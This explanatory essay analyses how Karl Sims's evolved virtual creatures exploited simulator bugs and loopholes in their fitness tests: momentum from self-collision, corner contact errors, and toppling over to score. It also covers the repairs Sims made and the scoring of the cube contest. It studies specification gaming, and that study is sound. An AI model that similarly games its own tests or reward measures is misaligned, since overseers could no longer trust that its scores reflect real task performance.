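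Self-collision can still contribute to real movement. If a creature standing on the ground swings a heavy arm upwards, the ground pushes harder on the creature while the arm speeds up, which gives the arm upward momentum. When the arm then hits the trunk, it transfers some of that momentum and pulls the trunk up with it.

Friction allows something similar on level ground. A creature can swing a paddle forward so gently that friction holds its body still, then hit itself hard enough at the end of the swing to make the body slide. It can therefore cross a floor this way, though clumsily. The movement is a simulator fault only if the creature's centre of mass gains momentum that didn't come from the ground or the water, so a video wouldn't be enough to prove a fault.

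A creature made of two 5 kg blocks, one above the other, can illustrate the fault if we ignore the joint between them. The blocks collide in mid-air, with the upper one moving down at 3 metres per second and the lower one moving up at the same speed, so their total momentum is zero. In a perfectly elastic collision, the upper block receives an impulse (force multiplied by time) of 30 N·s upwards and the lower block receives 30 N·s downwards. They bounce apart, each at 3 metres per second, and the total momentum is still zero.

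Suppose a faulty program applies the upward impulse and leaves out the downward one. Both blocks now move upwards at 3 metres per second, and the creature has a net 30 N·s that came from nowhere:

$$v = \frac{30}{10} = 3 \text{ m/s}, \qquad h = \frac{v^2}{2g} = \frac{9}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 0.46 \text{ m}$$

The blocks' kinetic energy is 45 joules both before and after the clap, so a programmer who checked only the energy of the collision would miss that the creature has gained momentum from nothing. Gravity removes about 98 N·s of upward momentum from a 10 kg creature every second, but a creature that clapped four times per second would gain 120 N·s in the same time, so it would keep rising for as long as it kept clapping.

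### How the simulator handled contact

Sims described the published simulator's collision code in a few sentences. Nobody has reported how much of that code was already in place when the creatures found the fault.

The program first finds which parts touch. A creature of 20 parts has 190 possible pairs, and testing each pair exactly at every step would waste time. The program therefore encloses the parts in a hierarchy of bounding boxes, which are quick to compare. If two boxes don't overlap, nothing in one can touch anything in the other, so one comparison can rule out a whole group of parts. The program then tests only the remaining pairs exactly for penetration. It also tests for penetration of the ground, if the world has one.

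Two parts that are apart at the end of one integration step may overlap by the end of the next. If a new overlap is deeper than a set tolerance, the program shortens the step it has just taken.

Parts that share a joint need different treatment because they always touch where they join. Sims let them overlap but not rotate all the way through each other. When testing for a collision between two connected parts, the program ignores the half of the smaller part nearest the joint. A limb 3 units long can therefore swing freely until its outer 1.5 units hit the trunk it is attached to.

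The program responds to fast collisions with an impulse, which changes the velocities of the parts instantly, and to slow contacts with a penalty spring, an imaginary spring that pushes the parts apart harder the more they overlap. Impulses alone would make a resting block bounce slightly on the floor without ever settling. Springs alone would need to be very stiff to stop a fast part, which would force the simulator to take very short time steps. Sims could set the bounciness and friction of contacts.

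### Where the extra motion could come from

Sims hasn't published the faulty code, so the following is a general analysis of where a procedure like this one can add momentum or energy. The numbers are invented.

The missing impulse in the example above could come from a mistake in the order of calculation. The program has to calculate the impulse from the speed at which the two blocks approach each other, here 6 metres per second, and apply it to both. If it instead updates the upper block first and then recalculates the impulse for the lower one, both blocks are by then moving up at 3 metres per second. Their approach speed is now zero, so the lower block receives no impulse.

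Corners can cause a different mistake, because they make it hard to decide which way to push. When a corner sinks into the middle of a face, the right direction is straight out of that face, but when two corners meet, each has two or three faces nearby. For example, two blocks might sit side by side, tilted as mirror images, so that a corner of the left block points at a corner of the right one and overlaps it slightly. At each corner, the upper face slopes at 30 degrees to the horizontal and the lower face is steep.

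A simple rule is to push each corner out through the nearest face of the block it has entered. Here that is the upper face for both corners, so the rule pushes the left block up and to the left, and the right block up and to the right. If the program calculates the two pushes separately, their sideways components cancel but their upward components add. Each impulse is 17.3 N·s at 60 degrees above the horizontal, which gives 15 N·s of upward momentum. The total is again 30 N·s, and the 10 kg creature rises 46 cm. A correct program would choose a single line for the contact and push the two blocks in opposite directions along it.

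Penalty springs can add energy even when the pushes on the two parts are equal and opposite. Take a part of 0.5 kg that approaches a much heavier one at 3 metres per second. In a step of 1/150 second it travels 2 cm, so it can be 2 cm deep before the program first notices the contact. It has lost no speed on the way in, because nothing has resisted it yet. With a stiffness $k$ of 20,000 newtons per metre, a spring that suddenly appears at a compression $x$ of 2 cm already holds

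$$\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 20{,}000 \times 0.02^2 = 4 \text{ J}$$

The part arrives at 3 metres per second, with 2.25 joules of kinetic energy. If the spring has no damping, the part leaves at 5 metres per second, with 6.25 joules. The vibrating soft robots of Cheney and colleagues exploited the same kind of error in their contact with the ground. Sims's limit on new penetrations reduces this energy gain. With a tolerance of 2 mm, the spring would start with only 0.04 joules, and the part would leave at 3.03 metres per second.

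An error of this kind doesn't change the creature's total momentum, so it can't lift a creature that is already in the air, but it can lift one that is on the ground. When the spring drives two parts apart too hard, the lower one slams into the ground and the ground pushes back, which is an external force like the one in a real jump. Whether the program created momentum or only energy, an observer sees the creature shoot upwards after two of its parts touch.

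Using two methods of collision response can cause another error. After an impulse reverses a fast collision, the parts may still overlap a little. If the program then treats the contact as slow, a penalty spring pushes the parts again after they have had their full bounce.

The ambiguous direction at corners best fits the report by Lehman and colleagues, since it explains why the corners had to meet in a certain way. Witham's phrase "gain momentum" fits both this error and the mistake in the order of calculation. But it could also be a loose description of an energy error, so the wording isn't enough to identify the bug.

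A better integration method would have fixed most of the errors behind the twitching swimmers, but it can't correct a wrong impulse. An impulse changes the velocities instantly, so even an accurate integrator then computes the motion from velocities that are already wrong.

Evolution could easily have found such an error. A limb driven by a single oscillator can hit another part repeatedly, and small mutations in the limb's length or position change where they meet. If Sims scored jumpers by their maximum height, one lucky contact during a trial was enough to put a creature among the survivors. Its offspring could inherit the arrangement of parts that produced the contact, and later mutations could make the contact more reliable.

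### Creatures that overlap at birth

Some genotypes describe bodies whose parts overlap before the creature moves. For example, two limbs may grow from neighbouring points on the same trunk, or a chain of segments may curl back into itself. Only connected parts are allowed to overlap, so any other overlap would trigger the collision response as soon as the trial began.

A jumper could exploit this. With the stiffness used above, two parts that initially overlapped by 10 cm would start with 100 joules in the penalty spring between them. If all that energy went into upward motion, it would lift a 10 kg creature about a metre. The creature would need no controller, since its body would work like a compressed spring.

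Sims's program checked for such bodies before the fitness test. It first gave a fitness of zero to creatures with more than a set number of parts. Then it ran a short simulation with collision detection and response switched on, so that overlapping parts could push each other apart. If they still overlapped, the creature also got a fitness of zero. If a random first generation had fewer creatures with positive fitness than were due to survive, the program replaced the zero-fitness creatures with new random genotypes.

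The short simulation released the energy of any overlap before scoring started. Sims didn't say whether the program also brought the parts to rest afterwards. If the parts kept the speed they gained while separating, a creature could have started its trial already moving. The short simulation also couldn't prevent the corner exploit, because those creatures could start with their parts apart and bring them together during the trial.

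### The repair

Lehman and colleagues write that someone patched the exploits and that the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Neither they nor Hayles nor Witham describe the patch. Sims doesn't mention the corner exploit in his papers. He gives only a general warning about energy leaks, adding that letting creatures find the bugs is a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one.

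Several features of the published simulator would have reduced errors of this kind, especially the limit on how deeply parts could penetrate each other, but Sims may have built them in from the start rather than adding them later to fix the fault. He probably did not fix it by switching off self-collision and letting a creature's parts pass through one another, because the published program still tested pairs of parts for penetration, and its contact sensors still responded when a creature touched itself.

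## Walking and the creatures that fell over

Sims used "walking" to mean any way of crossing the ground. For the land test, the program turned on gravity, turned off the drag of the water, and added a fixed, flat ground with friction. Fitness was again speed, but the program ignored vertical velocity, so a creature gained nothing by dropping or bouncing on the spot. Lehman and colleagues describe the measure as average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds.

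Sims had hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the first runs produced creatures that fell over. Lehman and colleagues describe them as tall and rigid, and say that some turned somersaults, which kept them moving forwards for longer. Sims mentioned the problem only briefly in 1994, warning that creatures on land can reach high velocities by simply falling over. Neither account gives measurements.

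Creatures that fell over exploited a loophole in the test, since a tall body would fall the same way and earn the same score in a flawless simulator. The energy for the fall came from the starting position, because the program stood each creature upright. A uniform pole of mass $m$ and height $H$ has its centre of mass at $H/2$, so it starts with potential energy of about $mgH/2$ that no effector had to supply.

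### What a fall is worth

Suppose that friction holds the foot of the pole in place while the pole topples. When it lies flat, its centre of mass is $H/2$ from the foot. Over ten seconds, its average horizontal speed is

$$\frac{H/2}{10} = \frac{H}{20} \text{ metres per second}$$

A 2 m pole that falls over moves its centre by 1 m and scores 0.1 m/s, while a 20 m pole moves its centre by 10 m and scores 1 m/s. If both were among the survivors, the taller one would have ten times as many offspring. Evolution can get from the short pole to the tall one gradually, because the score rises in proportion to height. Twenty-five mutations that each made the pole 10% taller would be enough, and Sims's runs lasted 50 to 100 generations.

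The rule for effector strength puts large creatures at a disadvantage when they move under their own power, but doubling the height of a creature that only falls doubles its score. A falling creature can do without effectors or neurons, but it has to be stiff, because a limp tower would crumple and land closer to its base. One of Sims's seven joint types was rigid, so the genetic code could describe a stiff tower directly.

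The length of the trial puts a limit on useful height, since tall poles fall slowly. A pole that starts at rest, leaning at a small angle $\theta_0$ (in radians), takes about

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2H}{3g}}\;\ln\frac{3.31}{\theta_0}$$

to reach the ground. With a lean of one degree, the 2 m pole takes 1.9 seconds and the 20 m pole 6.1 seconds. A pole taller than about 53 m would still be in the air when the trial ended, though a greater lean would bring it down sooner.

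The fall earns its score only because of friction. On a frictionless floor, nothing pushes the pole sideways, so its foot slides back and its centre drops straight down. *The falling pencil* (2021), a mathematical study of this motion, also considers a frictionless table with a small step behind the pencil's foot. The step stops the foot from sliding backwards, and the pencil at first falls as if it were hinged there. When its angle from the vertical reaches about 48 degrees (the angle whose cosine is 2/3), the foot leaves the step and the whole pencil drifts forwards. At that moment its centre has a horizontal speed of

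$$v = \frac{\sqrt{gH}}{3}$$

which is 1.5 m/s for a 2 m pole and 4.7 m/s for a 20 m pole. A fall therefore produces several times the speed that the average of $H/20$ suggests, but a pole that lands flat on rough ground soon loses it.

A somersault preserves some of that speed. If a creature rolled on until its centre had travelled one more body length, it would cover $3H/2$ instead of $H/2$ and triple its score. A straight pole somersaults poorly because it hits the ground along its whole length at once, while a bent or lumpy body can roll over its corners.

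A longer trial would have weakened the exploit without removing it. Doubling the trial to twenty seconds would halve the score for a given pole's fall and leave a steady walker's score unchanged, but a pole twice as tall would recover the lost score, and every test would take twice the computing time. Giving extra weight to the final seconds, as Sims did for swimmers, would penalise an early fall but reward a late one, such as that of a 50 m pole with a lean of one degree, which lands after 9.7 seconds.

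### The settling phase

Sims instead removed the stored energy before scoring began. His *settling phase* lets each creature sink to a resting position in four steps:

1. The program places the creature on the ground, sets friction to zero and applies no effector forces.
2. It runs the physics. An unstable tower topples, and loose limbs fold or slide outwards.
3. It follows the height of the centre of mass until that height reaches a stable minimum.
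4. It restores friction and effector forces, and the scored trial begins.

With its effectors off, a creature can't hold itself up or start moving early. Sims didn't explain why he also removed friction, but friction can prop up a body that would otherwise collapse, as it does with a ladder against a wall or a pair of splayed legs. Without it, the supports slide and the body falls.

Without friction, the fall also can't carry the creature sideways. A level, frictionless floor can only push straight up, so if the creature starts at rest, its centre of mass gains no horizontal velocity. The centre of mass of the 20 m pole drops nearly 10 m without moving sideways. If friction had stayed on, a creature could have entered the scored trial while still rolling from its fall.

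However, a stable minimum needn't be the lowest position a body can reach. A rigid block 20 m high and 2 m wide, for example, stands firmly and stays upright through the settling phase. To topple it, an effector has to tilt it by 5.7 degrees, which raises its centre by only 5 cm. The centre then falls about 9 m, so the fall releases roughly 180 times the energy the push required. The centre ends up 11 m from where it started, for a score of 1.1 m/s, slightly more than the thin pole scored before the repair.

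The effector rule makes it harder for a large tower to tip itself over, but a tower with a narrower base needs less of a push. If the base is half a metre wide, the tower's centre has to rise by only 3 mm. Neither Sims nor Lehman and colleagues report such a tower among the walkers that evolved after the repair. Falling was still a concern in the contest for the cube, where Sims added a rule about starting positions.

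The settling phase also depends on how the program recognises a stable minimum, which Sims didn't specify. A tall pole near its balance point hardly moves at first. On a frictionless floor, the centre of a 20 m pole leaning one degree drops about 1 cm in the first second, and if the pole leans only a tenth of a degree, it drops about a tenth of a millimetre. A program that treated such slow movement as rest would start the trial with almost the entire fall still to come.

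Settling doesn't prevent a creature from using its own effectors to make a one-time gain. Taylor and Massey report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that creatures in their rebuild of Sims's system started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any lasting locomotion. A creature could also unfold this way after settling.

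The safeguard against creatures that simply fall over still allows falling as part of a gait. A creature can walk by repeatedly tipping forwards and getting up, as long as its effectors lift it each time.

### What evolved under the corrected test

After the free fall was removed, the walking test still produced a surprising number of simple creatures. Many shuffled or hobbled along at fairly high speeds, and some used the corners of their parts in gaits that reminded Sims of lizards. Hayles writes that the land creatures in the video "clump along".

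The settling phase may have favoured low, shuffling movement. Without friction or muscle force during that phase, an animal with loose knees and hips would sprawl on its belly, so a creature built like that had to begin its trial by standing up. A creature that could move while lying down started covering distance at once. Sims doesn't discuss this, and simple gaits may have been common simply because they need little circuitry.

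Some creatures moved forward by wagging an appendage in the air, which rocked their bodies back and forth. The appendage never touched the ground, so the forward push had to come from friction under the rest of the body. One way to produce that push is to vary how hard the body presses on the ground during each swing.

Take a 10 kg creature with a 2 kg appendage on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Standing still, the creature presses on the ground with 98 newtons. Let the appendage swing along a line that slopes up towards the front:

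- As it accelerates up and forwards, it pushes the rest of the body down and back. If the upward acceleration is 5 m/s², the load on the ground rises to 108 newtons, so friction can resist up to 54.
- As it accelerates down and back, it pulls the rest of the body up and forwards. The load falls to 88 newtons, and friction can resist only 44.

If the horizontal push is 49 newtons each way, the body stays still during the backward push and slips during the forward one, so repeated swings carry the creature forwards. A swing straight up and down, or one that sloped the other way, would not carry it forwards. Sims's creatures may have rocked from edge to edge rather than slipped, but their contact with the ground also had to differ between the two halves of the swing.

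Other runs produced more complicated walkers. Some creatures pushed or pulled themselves along like inchworms. This gait can use friction in much the same way, if the rear carries more weight while the front reaches out and the front carries more while the rear catches up. Other creatures crawled or walked using one or more leg-like appendages. A few hoppers raised and lowered arm-like structures to bound along at fairly high speeds. Sims published no speeds for any of these gaits, so it is unclear whether the more complicated creatures were faster than the shufflers.

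Sims started a few runs with creatures from earlier ones, including a water snake that he moved to land. Its swimming stroke could hardly have worked there, because friction acts against the direction in which a part slides, whichever way the part faces, so a slanting segment that swings sideways gets no forward push. The snake's crawling descendants needed another way to grip the ground, perhaps by lifting some segments while others pressed down. Sims didn't describe the gait that evolved.

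### Following a light

Sims ran the light-following test both on land and in water, and it produced a wide variety of walkers and swimmers. On land, averaging the score over several positions of the light gives some protection against creatures that score by falling, even without a settling phase. Suppose the light is ahead of the creature in one trial, behind it in another, and to the left and right in two more. A pole that always topples forwards approaches the light in the first trial, moves away from it by the same amount in the second, and makes almost no progress in the other two, so its average score is about zero however tall it is. To score by falling, a creature would have to use its photosensors to choose which way to fall, which is already a crude form of following.

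The average is less effective at eliminating creatures that steer well only some of the time. Suppose that one creature approaches the light at 1 m/s from every starting angle. Another moves at 1.5 m/s but goes round in circles when the light is behind it. With the four lights above, the first scores 1 and the second scores

$$\frac{1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0}{4} = 1.125$$

so the creature that fails at one angle has more offspring. If the program had used each creature's worst trial instead of the average, the first would have won by 1 to 0. Angles that none of the trials covered would not have counted under either rule.

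Some of the evolved creatures failed to turn when the light was at certain angles, but Sims didn't analyse why. The photosensor signals may be one cause. The left-right signal is strongest when the light is directly to one side and falls to zero when it is straight ahead or straight behind. A creature that steered by this signal alone would turn sharply towards a light at its side but only weakly towards one almost directly behind it, and could walk away from the light for much of the trial. The front-back signal distinguishes a light ahead from one behind, but the controller has to evolve a connection that uses it.

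Once Sims had a reliable follower, he could lead it along any path he liked by moving the light.

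## The contest for the cube

Sims put one light inside the cube and another, of a different colour, at the opponent's centre of mass, so a creature's photosensors could give it the direction of both. He didn't simulate shadows, so a creature could sense the cube even when its opponent was in the way.

The program placed the cube in the middle of the flat ground, with a creature on each side. It rotated one creature by 180 degrees so that the cube lay in the same direction relative to each creature's body. This let a creature that always set off the same way compete from either side. The program then switched on both controllers and ran the physics for eight simulated seconds. If neither creature moved for a second, it stopped the contest and scored it at that point.

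### The score

The score depends on where things are at the end of the contest. The program finds the point on each creature's surface that is nearest to the centre of the cube and measures the distance between them. If these distances are $d_1$ for the first creature and $d_2$ for the second, the first one's fitness is

$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

and the second one's is the same with $d_1$ and $d_2$ exchanged. Suppose the first creature ends 1 unit from the cube's centre and the second 3 units. Then $f_1 = 1 + 2/4 = 1.5$ and $f_2 = 1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. The two scores always add up to 2, and a tie gives each creature 1.

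Sims scored creatures by their margin of victory, not just by whether they won, because he wanted them to win by as much as possible. The formula simplifies to $2d_2/(d_1 + d_2)$, which depends only on the ratio of the two distances. In the example, the first creature could raise its score to 1.71 either by halving its own distance to 0.5 or by driving its opponent out from 3 units to 6. Keeping the opponent away was therefore worth as much as getting closer, as Sims intended.

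Two creatures that both touch the cube would often tie, so Sims gave extra credit for surrounding it. If a creature touched the side of the cube facing away from its centre of mass, the program reduced its measured distance to the cube's centre. Suppose the cube's edges are 1 unit long and two creatures are pressed against opposite faces, each 0.5 from the centre. If one reaches over the cube to the far face and the program cuts its distance to 0.3, it wins by 1.25 to 0.75. Sims didn't publish the size of the reduction. He called the rule an approximation, and a single thin arm hooked over the cube satisfies it as well as a body wrapped around the cube.

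The reduction works only because the program measures to the centre of the cube, which keeps every distance above zero. If it measured to the surface, a creature that was the only one touching the cube would score 2 however near its opponent was, and would gain nothing by pushing the opponent away. If both creatures touched the cube, both distances would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero.

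### Falling onto the cube

A tall creature could win this contest by falling over. For example, a thin pole 3 metres high might start 3 metres from the centre of a cube with 1-metre edges, leaning one degree towards it. The pole would come to rest against the cube in a little over two seconds, about 0.65 metres from the centre. If its opponent also started 3 metres from the centre and didn't move, the pole would win by 1.64 to 0.36 without using an effector.

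Sims called this strategy inelegant and took two measures against it. First, the program relaxed each body under gravity, much as in the settling phase of the walking test. Then it pushed the creature towards the cube until it touched a slanted plane, which rose from the ground and leaned away from the cube over the creature's starting zone. Taller creatures touched the plane further back, so they started further from the cube. The plane only set the starting position and was not part of the simulation that followed.

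How well the plane works depends on its slope. If its foot is a distance $s$ from the cube's centre and it rises at an angle $\alpha$ to the ground, an upright pole of height $H$ has to start at a distance of

$$s + \frac{H}{\tan\alpha}$$

A pole of height $H$ has to start farther back than a flat creature, but when it falls forwards, its tip lands $H$ closer to the cube than its base. With the plane at 45 degrees, the two effects cancel, and the tip lands at distance $s$ however tall the pole is. A flat creature starts at about that distance, so the pole gains no advantage over a flat opponent that lies still. With a steeper plane, a tall enough pole could still reach the cube. At 60 degrees with $s$ = 3 metres, a pole of 7.1 metres or more would reach the cube's centre. Sims didn't give the angle. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, describe a rebuild of the contest with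 a plane at 45 degrees.

Sims claimed only that the plane "helps prevent" falling onto the cube and that relaxing the body discourages it further. The two measures don't rule it out, and he reported that some evolved creatures reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube. At 45 degrees, a falling creature still has to cover the last distance $s$, which it can do by unfolding an arm on the way down. A creature could also start low and close to the cube, raise itself with its effectors and then drop. Unlike a rigid pole, such creatures needed working joints and a controller, though part of their reach still came from the fall.

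Hayles gives a somewhat different account, in which exceptionally tall creatures evolved and won by falling, and Sims responded with a formula for the starting position and a limit on height. In his own account, Sims doesn't say that he saw such creatures or capped their height, though he does mention a cap on the number of parts. Hayles's "formula" may be the slanted plane, which makes taller creatures start farther back.

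### Choosing the opponents

A creature that always ends 1 unit from the cube scores 1.5 against an opponent that ends 3 units away and 0.67 against one that ends half a unit away. The program therefore needed to pair creatures fairly without running too many simulations.

Sims compared several patterns of competition. Reynolds's *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, from the same conference, includes a similar comparison. The figures below are for one species of $N$ creatures.

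| Pattern | Contests per generation | With 300 creatures | Opponents per creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against all | $(N^2 - N)/2$ | 44,850 | 299 |
| Each against $k$ random opponents | $Nk$ | 1,800 for $k = 6$ | 6 |
| Knockout tournament | $N - 1$ | 299 | 1 to 9 |
| All against the previous best | $N - 1$ | 299 | 1 |
| Random pairs | $N/2$ | 150 | 1 |

Playing all against all gives the most reliable average, but it takes 150 times as many contests as playing all against the best. Sims reported about four hours for a run of 100 generations on 32 processors. If the time grew in proportion to the number of contests, all against all would have taken about 25 days.

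Pairing creatures at random takes the least computation, but a weak creature can do well by drawing a weaker opponent. Testing each creature against several random opponents reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. Reynolds, who evolved steering programs for simulated vehicles that played tag, tested each program against six others and still worried that a mediocre one could get lucky and take over the population. To prevent this, he chose half of the programs for removal without regard to their scores. A knockout tournament finds one winner efficiently, but a good creature may lose to a better one in the first round, and the format doesn't suit two species whose members compete only against the other species.

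Sims preferred to match every creature against the best one of the previous generation. This takes few contests and gives all the creatures the same proven opponent. Reynolds counts $N$ contests for this pattern where Sims counts $N - 1$, presumably because Sims left out the champion's match against itself. The survivors of each generation had to play again because the champion could change, so a run of 100 generations came to about 29,900 contests, or 66 hours of simulated time. That is almost the same as for the solo tests, but each simulation now contained two creatures and a cube, which may explain why a run took four hours instead of three.

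Sims tried several of the patterns with one species and with two, and judged the results subjectively. He found that the all-against-the-best pattern gave the most "interesting" results, and that two species gave more interesting interactions than one. He had no overall measure of success, because each score is relative to the opponent. Two creatures that never leave their starting zones tie at 1, and so do two expert players. His judgment is evidence only of which pattern produced behaviour he liked to watch, and other researchers can't check it against numbers.

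Miconi and Channon later found a more definite advantage of Sims's scoring. When their program counted only wins and losses between two species, one species would come to beat every member of the other. All the losers then had the same record, so selection could not favour any of them and their evolution became random. Sims's method avoids this by also distinguishing between losers. Suppose the champion always ends 0.5 from the cube's centre and three losers end at 4, 3 and 2. The losers score 0.22, 0.29 and 0.40, so the best of them can expect 1.8 times as many offspring as the worst, provided all three are among the survivors.

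The method also has a weakness, because a creature needs to beat only one opponent to become the next champion. Sims noted that the best creature's strategy can change suddenly from one generation to the next. In the first version of their rebuild, Miconi and Channon saw simple creatures displace sophisticated ones this way. Some champions moved well only while the sensors tracking their opponent gave familiar readings. An opponent that could do little except stay motionless or fall on one side could disrupt such a champion and replace it. The researchers removed half of the position sensors and copied Sims's harsher selection more closely, which made the problem much rarer, but a creature still occasionally became champion through a lucky win that it could not have repeated.

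### Two species over 100 generations

In most of Sims's runs, two species evolved side by side. Creatures bred only within their own species and competed only against members of the other. The program selected survivors in each species separately and kept the size of each population constant, so a species that lost every contest didn't die out.

Thomas Ray, who created the artificial-life program Tierra, saw the contest as a step away from ordinary optimisation. In *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures*, Ray (1996) argued that the opponent's form is an evolving part of the conditions for success, so the programmer did not specify a large part of the fitness function. He concluded that the system had a significant component of natural selection. However, the programmer still specified the cube, the eight-second limit and the scoring formula, and the opponent could change only how hard it was to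 score.

Progress varied widely between runs. Some species needed many generations to reach the cube at all, while others had a fairly successful method within the first 10 or 20. Sims plotted the relative fitness of the best creature of each species for four runs of 100 generations. In one of them, one species succeeded early and the other never found an effective way to counter it. In the other three, the species interacted more. In some runs the lead changed many times, and in others one species stayed ahead and faced only temporary challenges.

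Sims found that the most interesting runs were often those in which both species could reach the cube and then evolved ways to counter each other. Some counter-strategies exploited a narrow weakness that the other species fixed with a small change within a few generations. Others defeated the original strategy permanently, so the losing species had to evolve something new to regain the lead.

When the lead changes hands, both sides may be improving, or they may only be swapping one specialised trick for another. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, examined this in a rebuild that ran for 500 generations. They took 50 champions from each population, spread over the whole run, and had every champion of one population play every champion of the other, for a total of 2,500 contests. In one run, an early champion of the second population could beat all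 50 of its opponents, including those that evolved much later. Selection still replaced it with a creature that did slightly better against the current opposing champion. The first population then evolved a type that beat the replacement, although the discarded champion could have beaten that type.

Miconi and Channon also matched champions from different runs. Some that had beaten every opponent in their own run did much worse against outsiders. Sims had taken a similar precaution in 1994, when he collected the best creatures from many runs and played them against each other. He also started a few runs with these creatures so that they could evolve further against a new type of opponent. His play-offs are a better measure of a strategy's quality than the fitness curves, though he described the results in words, without a table of scores.

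### How the creatures played

Some creatures reached the cube by extending an arm onto it. Others crawled like inchworms or rolled, and a few walked on leg-like appendages. One roller had only three parts and tumbled forward by swinging two arms in a cycle.

Once they reached the cube, some creatures pushed the opponent away, or moved the cube and followed it. Others covered the cube to block the opponent. One large creature nudged the cube aside and pinned down its smaller opponent. An arm-like creature jabbed at its opponent before curling around the cube. Another large creature could walk away with the cube and beat some opponents by a wide margin, but it reached the cube slowly and tended to lose to faster creatures. The margin was wide because the formula gives a creature a higher score when its opponent is farther from the cube. A creature whose surface is 0.5 units from the cube's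 centre scores 1.71 if the opponent is 3 units from the centre, and 1.85 if it carries the cube away until that distance is 6 units.

Several two-armed creatures used the most successful strategy in the play-offs, batting the cube to the side with one arm and catching it with the other. This works particularly well against an opponent that heads for the middle of the arena without tracking the cube. If the opponent stops where the cube used to be, 2 units from the cube's new position, the batter wins 1.6 to 0.4, when it might otherwise have had to share the cube.

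The overall winner was a two-armed creature that moved the cube aside very quickly. It only narrowly beat a single arm that pushed the cube away and then used photosensors to follow it. If an opponent moved the cube in another direction, the arm groped towards its new position. The close result suggests that a fast fixed movement worked about as well as tracking the cube, at least against the opponents in that group.

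### Intended play and mere points

Sims meant the creatures to compete for control of the cube, and he designed the formula to reward both holding it and keeping the opponent away. So pushing, jabbing, covering, batting and carrying were all intended play, even where he hadn't foreseen the particular movement. Pinning is a borderline case, because a creature that holds its opponent 3 units from the cube and stays 1 unit away itself gets 1.5 points, although neither controls the cube. Sims didn't say whether the creature that pinned its opponent also had hold of the cube.

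Falling onto the cube is an odd loophole because the tower does get there first and may well keep the opponent off, whereas a creature that fell over in the walking test had not walked. Sims objected to how the tower reached the cube, because he wanted behaviour to evolve and a tower can fall without any. Hayles writes that his intentions become explicit where he steps in to encourage "interesting" evolution and prohibit "inelegant" solutions.

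The motionless champions in Miconi and Channon's rebuild are more like the creatures that fell over in the walking test. They scored well because their opponents failed, and they had no way to take the cube themselves. Testing each creature against several different opponents would have eliminated them, because standing still beats only a champion with that weakness.

Measuring only at the end leaves another gap. A creature that holds the cube for seven seconds and loses it in the eighth gets no credit for the seven, while one that is merely passing over the cube when time runs out gets full credit. Sims described a crab-like creature that walked forward well but continued blindly past the cube and over its opponent. With a slightly slower gait, it could have been on top of the cube when time ran out. Sims reported no creature that won this way, and averaging the distances over the last few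 seconds would have made such a win harder.

Sims wrote that most of the creatures behaved in much the same way whatever the opponent did. A creature that "blocked" its opponent by covering the cube may well have made the same movements in an empty arena. Only a few, such as the light-guided arm, adjusted to events during the contest. Viewers can easily credit the creatures with more than this. Hayles describes audiences who cheered the winners and saw motives and strategies in the blocks, even when they knew they were watching a computer program.

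Sims thought it might have been easier for evolution to adapt the species than to produce individuals that could adapt. Each creature faced only one opponent per generation, so a fixed routine that beat that opponent was enough, and the next generation could change the routine. He suggested running the contest with many species, so that a creature would have to defeat many different strategies to succeed. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, instead added physical combat between creatures.

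## Where the exploit reports come from and how far they agree

In his two papers of July 1994, Sims named no particular fault in his simulator. The earliest known mention of creatures that knocked their parts together is a mailing-list post from 1997. The account of the paddles comes from a 1999 essay, and that of the twitching swimmers from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in final form in 2020. The collection is the latest of these sources and the most detailed. Sims co-authored it, so he endorsed its details, but he was recalling work from 24 years earlier.

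### What Sims recorded in 1994

Both papers contain the same warning. Sims (1994) wrote that a simulation has to be reasonably accurate because bugs that leak energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He said the same of round-off errors, the tiny inaccuracies that arise because a computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits. He gave no example, but he called this way of finding bugs "often amusing", which suggests that he had seen it happen.

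Sims was more specific about falling, but he described simply falling over as a trick to prevent and didn't say that any creature had used it. For the walking test, he wrote that it "can be necessary" to stop creatures from gaining speed by falling over. For the cube, he explained that the slanted plane "helps prevent" the same trick. Neither sentence shows whether he had seen creatures do this or had only foreseen it. Lehman and colleagues report that he had seen it in the walking test, where tall, rigid creatures evolved in his first attempts. For the cube, Sims reported creatures that reached out while falling forward and landed on top of it, but neither he nor Lehman and colleagues mention tall ones that won just by toppling.

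Lack of space may explain some of these omissions. The SIGGRAPH paper has eight pages and the other has twelve, and Sims noted in both that physical simulation was not the paper's emphasis. Lehman and colleagues add, more generally, that such stories rarely fit the usual form of a scientific paper. Researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the new results.

Film could supply some of the missing evidence. On the web page for his 1994 video, Sims mentions outtakes called "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which show "unexpected methods of cheating". He doesn't list the methods or date the outtakes. He also recommends an episode of the American television series *Scientific American Frontiers*, which has additional footage of the creatures and shows the presenter, Alan Alda, discussing the project. TCM's catalogue entry, *Life's Big Questions*, dates the episode to 5 October 1994,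 about ten weeks after the SIGGRAPH conference, but doesn't list Sims among the people who appear.

Sims introduces the bloopers with the words "this video", which could mean the episode or a separate film. If the bloopers were part of the episode, viewers saw the exploits the same year the papers appeared. If they come from a separate film, nothing on his page shows when he released it.

Lehman and colleagues print still frames of a tall creature that falls and somersaults, and link to a video of it. They include no pictures or video of the twitching swimmers or the jumpers that exploited their corners.

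### How the story travelled

Witham posted his account on 24 December 1997, in a discussion of a video that another subscriber had seen. Hal Finney had cautioned that people sometimes "cook" such simulations to make a particular outcome more or less certain. Witham replied that the work sounded like Sims's and that Sims's system was fairly general. His description agrees with the papers on most points that a reader can check. He mentions the jointed rectangular blocks, the neural network inside each block with its links to neighbouring blocks, and four of the five tasks, omitting only following a light. This accuracy makes his remark about the momentum bug somewhat more credible, though he doesn't say how he learned of the bug.

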